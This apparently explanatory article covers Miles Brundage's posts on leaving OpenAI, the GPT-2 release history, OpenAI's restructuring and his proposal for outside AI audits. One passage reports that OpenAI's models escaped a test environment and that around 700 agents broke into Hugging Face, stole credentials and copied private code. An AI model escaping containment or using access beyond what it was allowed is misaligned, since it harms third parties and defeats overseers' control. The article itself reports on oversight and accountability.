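# Miles Brundage's X account on AI policy and lab accountability

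## Who Miles Brundage is and what the posts on leaving OpenAI said

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to October 2024. He posts on X as @Miles_Brundage, mainly about OpenAI's conduct, AI law, outside audits of AI companies and the computing power that AI needs. People read the account largely because of his former job, in which he advised OpenAI's executives and board. Few other public commentators on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, have held such a role at a company that builds it.

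Before joining OpenAI, Brundage worked at the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research, studied for a doctorate at Arizona State University and held a research fellowship at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile by the Washington think tank CNAS. In his resignation essay, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he started at OpenAI as a scientist on the policy team, went on to lead its policy research and ended as senior advisor for AGI readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do, and AGI readiness is how well prepared a company, or the world, is to build and manage such AI safely. Brundage's staff developed OpenAI's expert red teaming programme, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous behaviour, according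 to *Miles Brundage*, a profile by the Institute for Progress (IFP). He now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Brundage says he spent "over six" years at OpenAI, while Kahn (2026) gives seven in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

### Where the posts can be read

Some of the posts are single remarks of a sentence or two, and others are threads of linked posts that make one argument. Longer versions of the same views are on Substack, a newsletter service, where Brundage listed about a dozen pieces between January and June 2025. They include a reaction to a speech by Vice President Vance and an essay on why policy should cover whole companies as well as individual AI systems. Many readers see an old post only as quoted in a news report or newsletter.

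Brundage's post of 23 October 2024 announcing his resignation shows what can be lost on that route. unwire.hk (2024), a Hong Kong technology site, embedded the post. In its one typed sentence, Brundage mentioned a message he had just sent to colleagues and pointed to a blog post in the next tweet. The message itself was in screenshots. *End of an Era*, Obsolete's newsletter article on the resignation, includes the message as text because its author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to transcribe the images. The transcription may contain errors, but it is probably sound, since its passage on what would happen to Brundage's team matches the essay almost word for word.

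A quotation also preserves only one version of a text. The newsletter Obsolete quoted a passage on China in which Brundage hoped that people would find a way "to demonstrate" that other countries do not see Western AI development as a threat. The Substack essay has "to ensure" instead. Brundage may have edited the essay after publication, or Obsolete may have misquoted it. The difference is small, but a reader with only one copy would not know about it. Quotations also usually omit replies, later corrections and the rest of a thread, along with the qualifications they contain. In the resignation essay, Brundage's most important qualification comes in the sentence after the one reporters often quoted.

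### The message to colleagues

Brundage told colleagues that he expected to have more impact in the non-profit sector, where he could publish more freely. Most of the message was about the people who were staying. He wrote that OpenAI needed employees committed to careful decisions about releasing models, including "internal deployment", the company's use of its own models, which he expected to matter more over time. He added that "we only have so much time to uplevel our culture and processes".

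He also reported that some colleagues were sad to see him go because he had often been willing to raise concerns. He took them to assume that speaking up was risky and that only some people could take the risk. Brundage thought that people nearly always overestimate that risk, and he told staff that they had an obligation to speak their minds, particularly when it was hard. His account of his colleagues is testimony that some OpenAI employees in 2024 talked as if dissent were risky. His claim that people overestimate the risk is the opinion of a senior adviser, who may well have faced less of it than a junior engineer.

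### The reasons for leaving

In the essay, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and declined to rank them. He lacked time for research he considered important, and he thought some of it would carry more weight from outside the industry. He wanted to be less biased and to look less biased, since he thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. As senior advisor, he had come to separate OpenAI's readiness from the world's. He had already told executives and the board what gaps he saw in OpenAI's readiness, and he believed he could do more for the world's readiness elsewhere.

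Brundage's most concrete testimony concerns publishing. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and its output was reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, "but for me the constraints have become too much". He is a very good witness to the rules because he both helped draft them and worked under them. But he named no paper that OpenAI had blocked or cut. The closest he came was mentioning an unpublished paper on "levels of AI", a framework his team was developing, which he hoped he and OpenAI could publish before long.

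Reporters went somewhat further. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what Brundage could say in published research, and *Obsolete* concluded that the company was policing his publications too harshly. Brundage's essay supports the claim that the limits had become intolerable to him, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI tightened its rules or the same rules became more burdensome as the company drew more attention.

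OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next project with funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not ask to review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

### The judgment on readiness

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He treated whether the labs and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question and did not answer it, though he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career. He said the answer would depend on how safety culture developed inside companies, how regulation affected their incentives, and how hard the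 safety problems were.

Brundage disliked the word AGI because it suggests a single threshold that a company either has or has not crossed. He used "ready for AGI" to mean something like being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems "safely, securely, and beneficially". Obsolete quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Someone who applies that definition to Brundage's judgment about readiness will think he meant readiness for one future machine, when he was describing a capacity that has to grow along with the technology.

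This is well-informed opinion. Brundage's job gave him a close view of OpenAI, but not of its competitors, and still less of "the world". He gave his list of gaps to OpenAI's executives and board but left it out of the essay, so outsiders cannot check the verdict item by item. His remark that the leadership would agree is closer to testimony, since he advised these people and thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for comments on an earlier draft. It also makes the judgment less startling than it looks in a headline, because a company can consistently believe that it is not ready for something it has not yet built.

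Brundage also wrote that there was no large gap between the capabilities that existed inside AI labs and those the public could use. As an insider, he was in a position to know this about OpenAI, but his observation describes October 2024 and isn't evidence about later years.

### What the essay said in OpenAI's favour

Brundage called the role he was leaving "essentially my dream job". He advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, especially on safety and security, and described recent additions to the board as steps in the right direction. He was pleased to see the company "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes".

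Brundage criticized the AI industry and said his comments were not specifically about OpenAI. He argued that companies and governments will not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, because private and public interests diverge. Companies also cannot verify that their rivals are being careful, so each expects the others to cut corners. He wanted regulation to change those incentives and asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly. In 2026 he told Kahn that AI firms "kind of write their own rules," and said he had learned at OpenAI how they settle the norms of safety testing among themselves.

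The essay's mildness may not fully reflect Brundage's views. He was still an employee when he published it, had shown drafts to Altman and other colleagues, and had an offer of support. Obsolete's author suggested another motive. If Brundage thought OpenAI's culture could still improve, he had reason not to scare off the safety-minded recruits who might improve it. The essay is consistent with that motive, since Brundage stressed how much depends on the people inside a company when regulation decides so little, but it is equally consistent with his having meant what he wrote.

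### What became of the team

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The economic research group, which had until recently been part of the team, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. OpenAI distributed the remaining staff among other teams, and Brundage was working with Joshua Achiam to hand some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. Brundage reported these changes without complaint, but The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* presented him as expressing "serious concerns about this development" and quoted his judgment about readiness as evidence. In the essay, he gives that judgment in answer to a different question, several paragraphs before he discusses what would happen to the team.

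Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, gave a fuller account of the closure in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. As The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, Campbell said the team studied the risks of AGI and worried particularly about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. She learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving the team. Members could look for other jobs at the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without "that kind of work".

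Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. Musk lost when the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Campbell's account of the closure still agrees with Brundage's on the main facts, and adds what reassignment meant for someone who wanted to keep doing the same research. She was less happy than Brundage about the board, and thought the directors who joined after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Brundage did not name the board additions he welcomed, so the two may have had different people in mind.

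OpenAI also disbanded the Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer revealed in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist", but he too had left by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It is unclear whether any of the projects Brundage handed over survived these moves.

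### How OpenAI and the press responded

An OpenAI spokesperson responded graciously, telling Meyer that independent research would give Brundage "the opportunity to have an impact on a wider scale" and that the company was excited to follow it. In the remarks Meyer quoted, the spokesperson neither accepted nor disputed the readiness judgment.

On X, AI figures who, according to Obsolete, usually agree on very little responded to the announcement with good wishes. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and frequent collaborator, called it the "end of an era". News reports mostly treated the resignation as one more in a series. Rafieyan's *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI* introduced Brundage as "just the latest". Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team working on control of future AI systems, had left in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had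 "taken a backseat to shiny products". Meyer added that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone by August. Fortune (2024) had attributed its account of those losses to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, rather than to company records.

Brundage did not make Leike's complaint, and attempts to infer it from what he wrote are guesswork. Meyer proposed that Brundage had been "getting layered", Silicon Valley slang for losing responsibilities to more senior hires, and that the transfer of the economists to Chatterji may have finally prompted him to leave. The narrowing of the job is documented, but Meyer acknowledged that nothing in the essay explicitly supported his conjecture about its effect on Brundage. Obsolete quoted an X user who reasoned that an adviser who has finished advising must have found that nobody was listening. That is possible, but Brundage reported only what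 he told the executives, not what they did with it. Obsolete's author suspected that OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company had influenced the timing, but Brundage did not say so.

In August 2026 The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counted AGI Readiness as the second of three safety structures that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and before Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded Preparedness. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned that autumn and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. These departures strengthen the case that OpenAI has had trouble keeping senior safety staff, but they are weak evidence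 about why Brundage left two years earlier, for which his own essay remains the best source.

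## Posts that check OpenAI's statements: GPT-2 and the restructuring

In the months after he left OpenAI, Brundage posted two threads that are easier to check than his judgment on readiness, because in each he responded to a document the company had published. In December 2024 he criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure, and in March 2025 he disputed its account of how it had released GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

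### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

GPT-2 was a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. *The hacker learns to trust*, a forum post, quotes part of the February 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI described a model that "generates coherent paragraphs of text" and performs rudimentary reading comprehension. These abilities look modest now, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a comparable model from scratch at around $20. At the time, OpenAI held back the full version because it feared misuse. Some academics thought the fear was overblown, and others suspected a publicity stunt.

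*How we think about safety and alignment* presents OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as the product of an outlook the company has since given up. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. It reasoned that it could only practise for that jump, by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it favours "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next one.

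According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage praised most of the document but objected to the passage on GPT-2. The 2019 release, he wrote, "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment", because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He also denied that any of the caution came from thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

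### The 2019 record

The dates support Brundage on the first point. In February 2019 OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which Brundage co-wrote and OpenAI published in August 2019 and updated that November, describes a "staged release", with time between successively larger models to study their risks and benefits. The paper is not independent evidence for Brundage's account, but he co-wrote it more than five years before the argument began.

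His claim about motives is harder to check. Nolan describes Brundage as intimately involved in the discussions about the release, so he can report the reasons people gave there, but not what every colleague privately believed. The February announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI gave malicious uses as its reason for holding back. But OpenAI also called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure and expected such concerns to grow over time. That sounds a little like the practice for later systems that OpenAI described in 2025, although a company can also practise for gradual progress.

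OpenAI has a better case on how cautious it was. Iterative deployment now usually means putting a company's newest system into wide use and learning from what happens. In 2019 OpenAI did nearly the opposite, holding back its newest system while the public used smaller ones. The feared misuse also did not appear on any scale, and OpenAI reported no strong evidence of it when it released the full model. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to the rival AI company Anthropic, drew a related conclusion in a retrospective quoted by Willison. He wrote that people may be right about what is coming and still have little chance of timing it correctly.

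In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the newsletter writer thezvi considers this hindsight. OpenAI's critics had wanted the full model released openly and immediately, when nobody knew what it would do. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI test whether it was harmless before giving up control. In thezvi's view, the fact that the model turned out to be harmless doesn't show that testing it was a mistake.

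On balance, Brundage is right that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and learned as it went. "100% consistent" is too strong, given how long OpenAI held back the largest model. OpenAI's account is weakest where it links that caution to a belief in sudden AGI, because the document offers no evidence for the link.

OpenAI seems to have changed the disputed passage. thezvi quotes it as saying that OpenAI "didn't release the model", but it now reads "initially didn't release the model". By adding "initially", OpenAI conceded the fact on which Brundage based his complaint. Other wording also differs, including the name of a core principle, so OpenAI probably revised the document generally. There is no evidence that Brundage's thread prompted the revision. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, and Brundage declined to add anything.

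### The burden of proof

Brundage cared about the history mainly because of what OpenAI might use it to justify. He wrote that the passage seemed to treat concerns as alarmist and put the burden of proof on anyone who was worried. By that standard, he wrote, the company would "just keep shipping" unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems."

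Before a release, a company can require its staff to show that a model is safe enough, or it can release the model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. There is rarely much evidence either way about a new kind of system, so the choice of default often decides the outcome. If people at OpenAI remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, the next employee to raise an alarm starts at a disadvantage.

But elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize". It foresaw models whose risks might be unacceptable even relative to their benefits, and said it might restrict some systems to trusted users. These passages are hard to reconcile with a rule that only overwhelming evidence counts. Brundage introduced his point with "It feels as if" and did not show that OpenAI had adopted such a rule, so his point is best read as a warning about the slant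 of one section.

The outside experts Nolan interviewed mostly criticized OpenAI, but they discussed its safety philosophy more than the events of 2019. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and makes small changes each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that pattern. He also had the impression that the company was preparing justifications for departing from its earlier standards. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, spoke of "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the document read like marketing.

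By August 2026, release practice had moved back towards something like the 2019 approach. After a series of cyber incidents at the major AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had also paused some work. These changes make staged release look less like a relic of mistaken beliefs about AGI, though they don't prove that GPT-2 needed so much care.

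### The plan for a public benefit corporation

The earlier thread, from December 2024, was about who would have the power to restrain OpenAI. Since 2019 a non-profit had controlled the company's for-profit arm. Returns to investors and employees were capped, and any profit above the cap was to go to the non-profit. On 27 December OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC).

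A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This duty is difficult to enforce, so becoming a PBC lets directors put a mission first but does little to make them do so. By May 2025, Delaware had allowed PBCs for more than ten years with no reported case of a shareholder successfully suing to enforce one's public mission, as the lawyer Tyler Whitmer pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*. In theory, a PBC's board could refuse a takeover by a buyer who would abandon the company's values, but "none of this has been litigated," Professor Dorff says in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*.

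Under the plan, the PBC would run OpenAI's business. The non-profit would receive shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in "health care, education, and science". It would become one of the best-resourced non-profits in history, but it would no longer control the company.

OpenAI's argument was mostly about money. In 2019 it had expected to need around $10 billion to build AGI, and by 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors were willing to back it but, at this scale, wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The existing structure also prevented the board from directly considering the interests of the people financing the work. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, similarly told LAist that non-profit status had made it difficult for OpenAI to raise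 capital and pay staff in shares.

That is a good argument for giving new investors ordinary shares but, as thezvi objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a weaker one for removing the profit caps on existing investments.

### Brundage's red flags

Brundage responded within a day with a thread about "red flags" in the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) mostly paraphrases the thread, so some of his exact reasoning is lost.

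One objection was that OpenAI had left important governance questions unanswered, such as how it would divide voting rights among stakeholders. This was a fair description of the announcement, in which OpenAI promised shares to the non-profit without explaining what voting rights they would carry. A large stake with few votes would give the non-profit income but little say in how the company was run.

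He also worried that a well-funded non-profit would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company". His concern seems to be that OpenAI could point to the charity's spending as proof that it was serving its mission, while the business behaved like any other. Brundage wanted the mission to keep its priority in product decisions too, including pricing and safety measures. Pricing is relevant to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity because prices affect who can use it.

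Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, made a similar criticism. "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI," he wrote. Like Brundage, he thought the company was replacing its mission with much less ambitious charity. He suggested that the non-profit should pay for AI governance, safety research and help with the effects on jobs. He objected to separating the mission from the company. Anthropic is itself a PBC, so he could hardly have objected to PBCs as such.

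### What the attorneys general secured

Opposition grew in the following months. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, signed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among others, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to demand answers from OpenAI and protect its charitable purpose. Less than two weeks earlier, twelve former OpenAI employees had asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Fortune reported.

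In May OpenAI changed course and said the non-profit would keep control of the PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, her California counterpart. In his thread, Brundage had raised several of the concerns that the attorneys general later acted on, but so had many other critics, and Delaware's account does not credit him.

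The two offices let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025 after obtaining concessions that relate to Brundage's objections. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions.

| Brundage's objection | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered governance questions, such as voting rights | Ordinary shares; no published division of votes | The non-profit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them; a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove some |
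| A rich charity could let the PBC become a "normal company" | A separate charity for health care, education and science, with no control of the business | The non-profit holds 26% and keeps a safety committee that can halt releases |
| The mission should govern product decisions, including pricing and safety | Directors balance the mission against other interests | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security; pricing has no such protection |

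The terms go furthest on voting rights, but investors could still use their power as shareholders to remove a director who seemed too devoted to the mission. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which limits the danger.

The safety terms are considerably stricter than ordinary PBC law. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. According to thezvi's paraphrase of California's agreement, the committee may not consider shareholder returns, competitive pressure or market timing. On all other matters, the directors balance interests as under ordinary PBC law, so Brundage's concern about pricing still applies.

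### What critics still dispute

Much depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, predicted that OpenAI would put most business decisions outside that category. thezvi quotes its list of these decisions, which includes pricing and the timing of releases. Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission does not also take priority in lobbying, and noted that a non-public document apparently describes the full scope of the committee's powers.

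Critics also doubt that the non-profit will use the powers it has. When the deal closed, every member of its board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the PBC's board. thezvi reports that Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. In Fortune (2026), Alnoor Ebrahim worried that neither body's mission statement explicitly mentions safety, which would make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. The attorneys general reduced that problem by requiring the PBC to follow OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that covers long-term safety.

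The non-profit lost two important rights. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the non-profit to govern but no longer does. The non-profit also gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. In return it received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. thezvi estimated the loss at more than $250 billion. Not For Private Gain said a full assessment was impossible without details of the caps, which OpenAI has not published. It also warned that the right to extra shares could reward the non-profit for favouring speed over caution.

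Even so, few of these critics would have preferred the original plan. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Whitmer called the non-profit's loss of control over AGI "poignant" but considered the concessions a significant win compared with the "flagrant misappropriation" first proposed. Despite the talk of theft, thezvi found the control rights about as good as one could hope for in a public benefit corporation.

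### How the terms have worked

Some evidence suggests that the safety committee does more than approve what OpenAI submits. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony and finds it encouraging, but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays occurred.

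In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 700 AI agents took part, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". That decision resembles the default Brundage had warned about in the GPT-2 thread, though one decision by incident responders is not enough to establish that it was company policy.

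It remains unclear whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. Its members are part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to supervising the company. The group campaigned against the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but many of the facts it relies on come from OpenAI's own disclosures.

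OpenAI's rules for dangerous models were also out of date. It last updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, in April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. By September 2026 it had classed a forthcoming model, Astra, as having critical cyber capabilities, though the framework still lacked the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and evaluation and began rewriting the framework. The company insisted that its new measures were more than a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

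The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the non-profit's board. As of early September, it had not named one. The two new directors it had appointed, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The PBC's first annual report on its progress towards the mission was also nearly due, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in the report which decisions it treats as matters of safety and security.

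## Posts that argue for outside audits of AI companies

Since 2025, Brundage has used the account mainly to argue for frontier AI audits, in which an outside body uses non-public information to check an AI company's safety and security claims and practices. The posts mostly promote the idea. He argues for it at length in essays and in a paper with dozens of co-authors, so the essays and paper are better evidence of what he proposes.

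In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage called the institute the culmination of 14 years' thinking about AI policy and pointed readers to an earlier paper for clues to its purpose. That paper, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), proposed third-party auditing and connected it with the fear of an AI arms race, in which each company expects its rivals to cut corners.

The essay on making policy for whole companies and another on standards, incentives and evidence, both from 2025, added to the argument. Audits supply evidence, but they achieve little without standards to compare it with and a reason for companies to meet those standards.

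AVERI launched in January 2026 with a thread on X and an essay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), published at the same time, sets out the full proposal for outside audits. The paper has 48 authors. According to a note on its first page, Brundage endorses all of it, but the others may not.

### Why published reports are not enough

Frontier AI companies already publish safety reports on their major models, and some bring in outside testers. Brundage and colleagues surveyed these arrangements in December 2025 and found that most testers had only the access ordinary users have. Some company reports left out the testers' names or methods. Companies that shared confidential information usually did so under private contracts, which gave the companies considerable influence over what the testers examined and published.

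Publishing more information would help only up to a point. Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, such as how a safeguard works, because attackers could use them. Most outsiders also lack the expertise to interpret what companies publish. A company may also use its most dangerous systems only internally. Brundage wants auditors to examine the secret material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

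Brundage thinks outside audits should appeal even to people who don't expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He told Kahn that independent laboratories test a vacuum cleaner's batteries before anyone buys it. His launch essay includes a graph that rates AI as receiving far less outside scrutiny than technologies that could endanger fewer lives in a single incident. But he had asked several AI systems to generate the scores, and he advised readers not to take the details seriously. In the paper, Brundage and his colleagues compare AI with other industries more carefully and include failures, treating the scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

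### What auditors would examine

An auditor would check whether a company's claims are true and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The paper covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harm that arises from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every serious case involving frontier AI. They left out slower social changes, such as people losing skills they hand over to machines.

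The audit would cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of the company overall. The company may run a riskier model elsewhere, or change the product's settings after the test. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. Someone who steals a model can also run it without the public version's safeguards. Auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and management as well as models. For example, a company that could not account for its chips might have done an undisclosed training run.

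Auditors would need internal records, staff interviews, and versions of the models without safeguards. To protect trade secrets, they might work on the company's premises or on its laptops, and they would face penalties for leaks. They would choose their own tests, and the company would promise not to train its models on them.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level measures how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

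| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training records; safety documents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
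| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; internal messages about safety and security | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The dates they give for the two highest levels depend on heavy investment starting soon.

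An invented example shows how the levels differ. Suppose a company claims that a filter stops its chatbot from helping with cyberattacks.

At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks sending dangerous requests to a company's chatbot with its filter on and then off. If the chatbot writes working attack code only when the filter is off, they can report that the filter stopped the standard attacks they tried. A more skilled attacker might still get past it, and the auditors largely take the company's word that its customers get the same filter.

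An AAL-2 audit lasts for months. The auditors repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it reported only favorable results, and they check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They also read the release records and ask staff how the company makes decisions in practice. They can then conclude that, in the systems they sampled, the filter works about as well as the company claims. They could still miss an unfiltered version made for a single customer, and a company determined to deceive them might well succeed.

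At AAL-3, auditors can examine any model or decision over several years and receive automatic alerts when someone changes the filter. They can conclude that the filter covers all the company's significant deployments and has stayed in place. Their certification lapses if either stops being true. The main remaining danger is elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring.

AAL-4 is for people who assume the company is cheating. Several independent teams use secure logs, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections to look for hidden copies of the model running without the filter. Brundage and colleagues think the world may need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. An entirely new method of evasion might still work.

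### How audits would spread

Brundage expects some of the pressure for audits to come from the market. Large businesses may want assurance before they buy AI, and governments could require audits of systems they buy for health or defence. Investors may want audits too. Kahn notes that shareholders could sue if an AI company goes public without using auditors and a safety failure then sinks its share price.

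Some insurers have started excluding harm caused by AI from their policies, and audits would give them the information to price it. But Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. That limits what insurers can do about the dangers that worry Brundage most. Customers' influence is also limited, because some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize selling to businesses.

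The paper also argues for legislation. Private firms would carry out the audits under public supervision, and an "auditor of auditors" would set standards and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. This arrangement is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. Brundage does not want governments to approve each system in advance. He wrote that this "will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI".

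By this standard, Brundage and colleagues judge that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security, only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover emotional dependence and similar harms. They find the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI more comprehensive. They also complain that existing AI laws generally require companies to have safety policies but set few requirements for their content. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a weak policy. The paper suggests adding audits to the existing transparency rules, but leaves open which standards the auditors should apply.

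Congress has taken up the idea of outside audits. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By early December it had not become law, and the revised version contained no binding federal safety standards. Auditors would have to rely heavily on the companies' own policies, the same weakness that Brundage and colleagues found in existing law.

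### AVERI's funding and independence

By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. The donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives. "These are people who know where the bodies are buried," Brundage told Kahn. Their donations are the clearest sign of how lab staff received the launch, though AVERI has not said how many gave or how much. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab offered free use of their models, which costs them little and does not commit them to being audited.

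On X, Brundage now argues for outside audits of AI companies, which AVERI exists to promote. If he persuades people that audits are essential, his organization becomes more important and can raise money more easily. AVERI has some protection against undue influence. It names its main donors, none of whom provides a majority of its funding, and Brundage answers to two other board members. It also does not plan to sell audits, although it will help run pilots.

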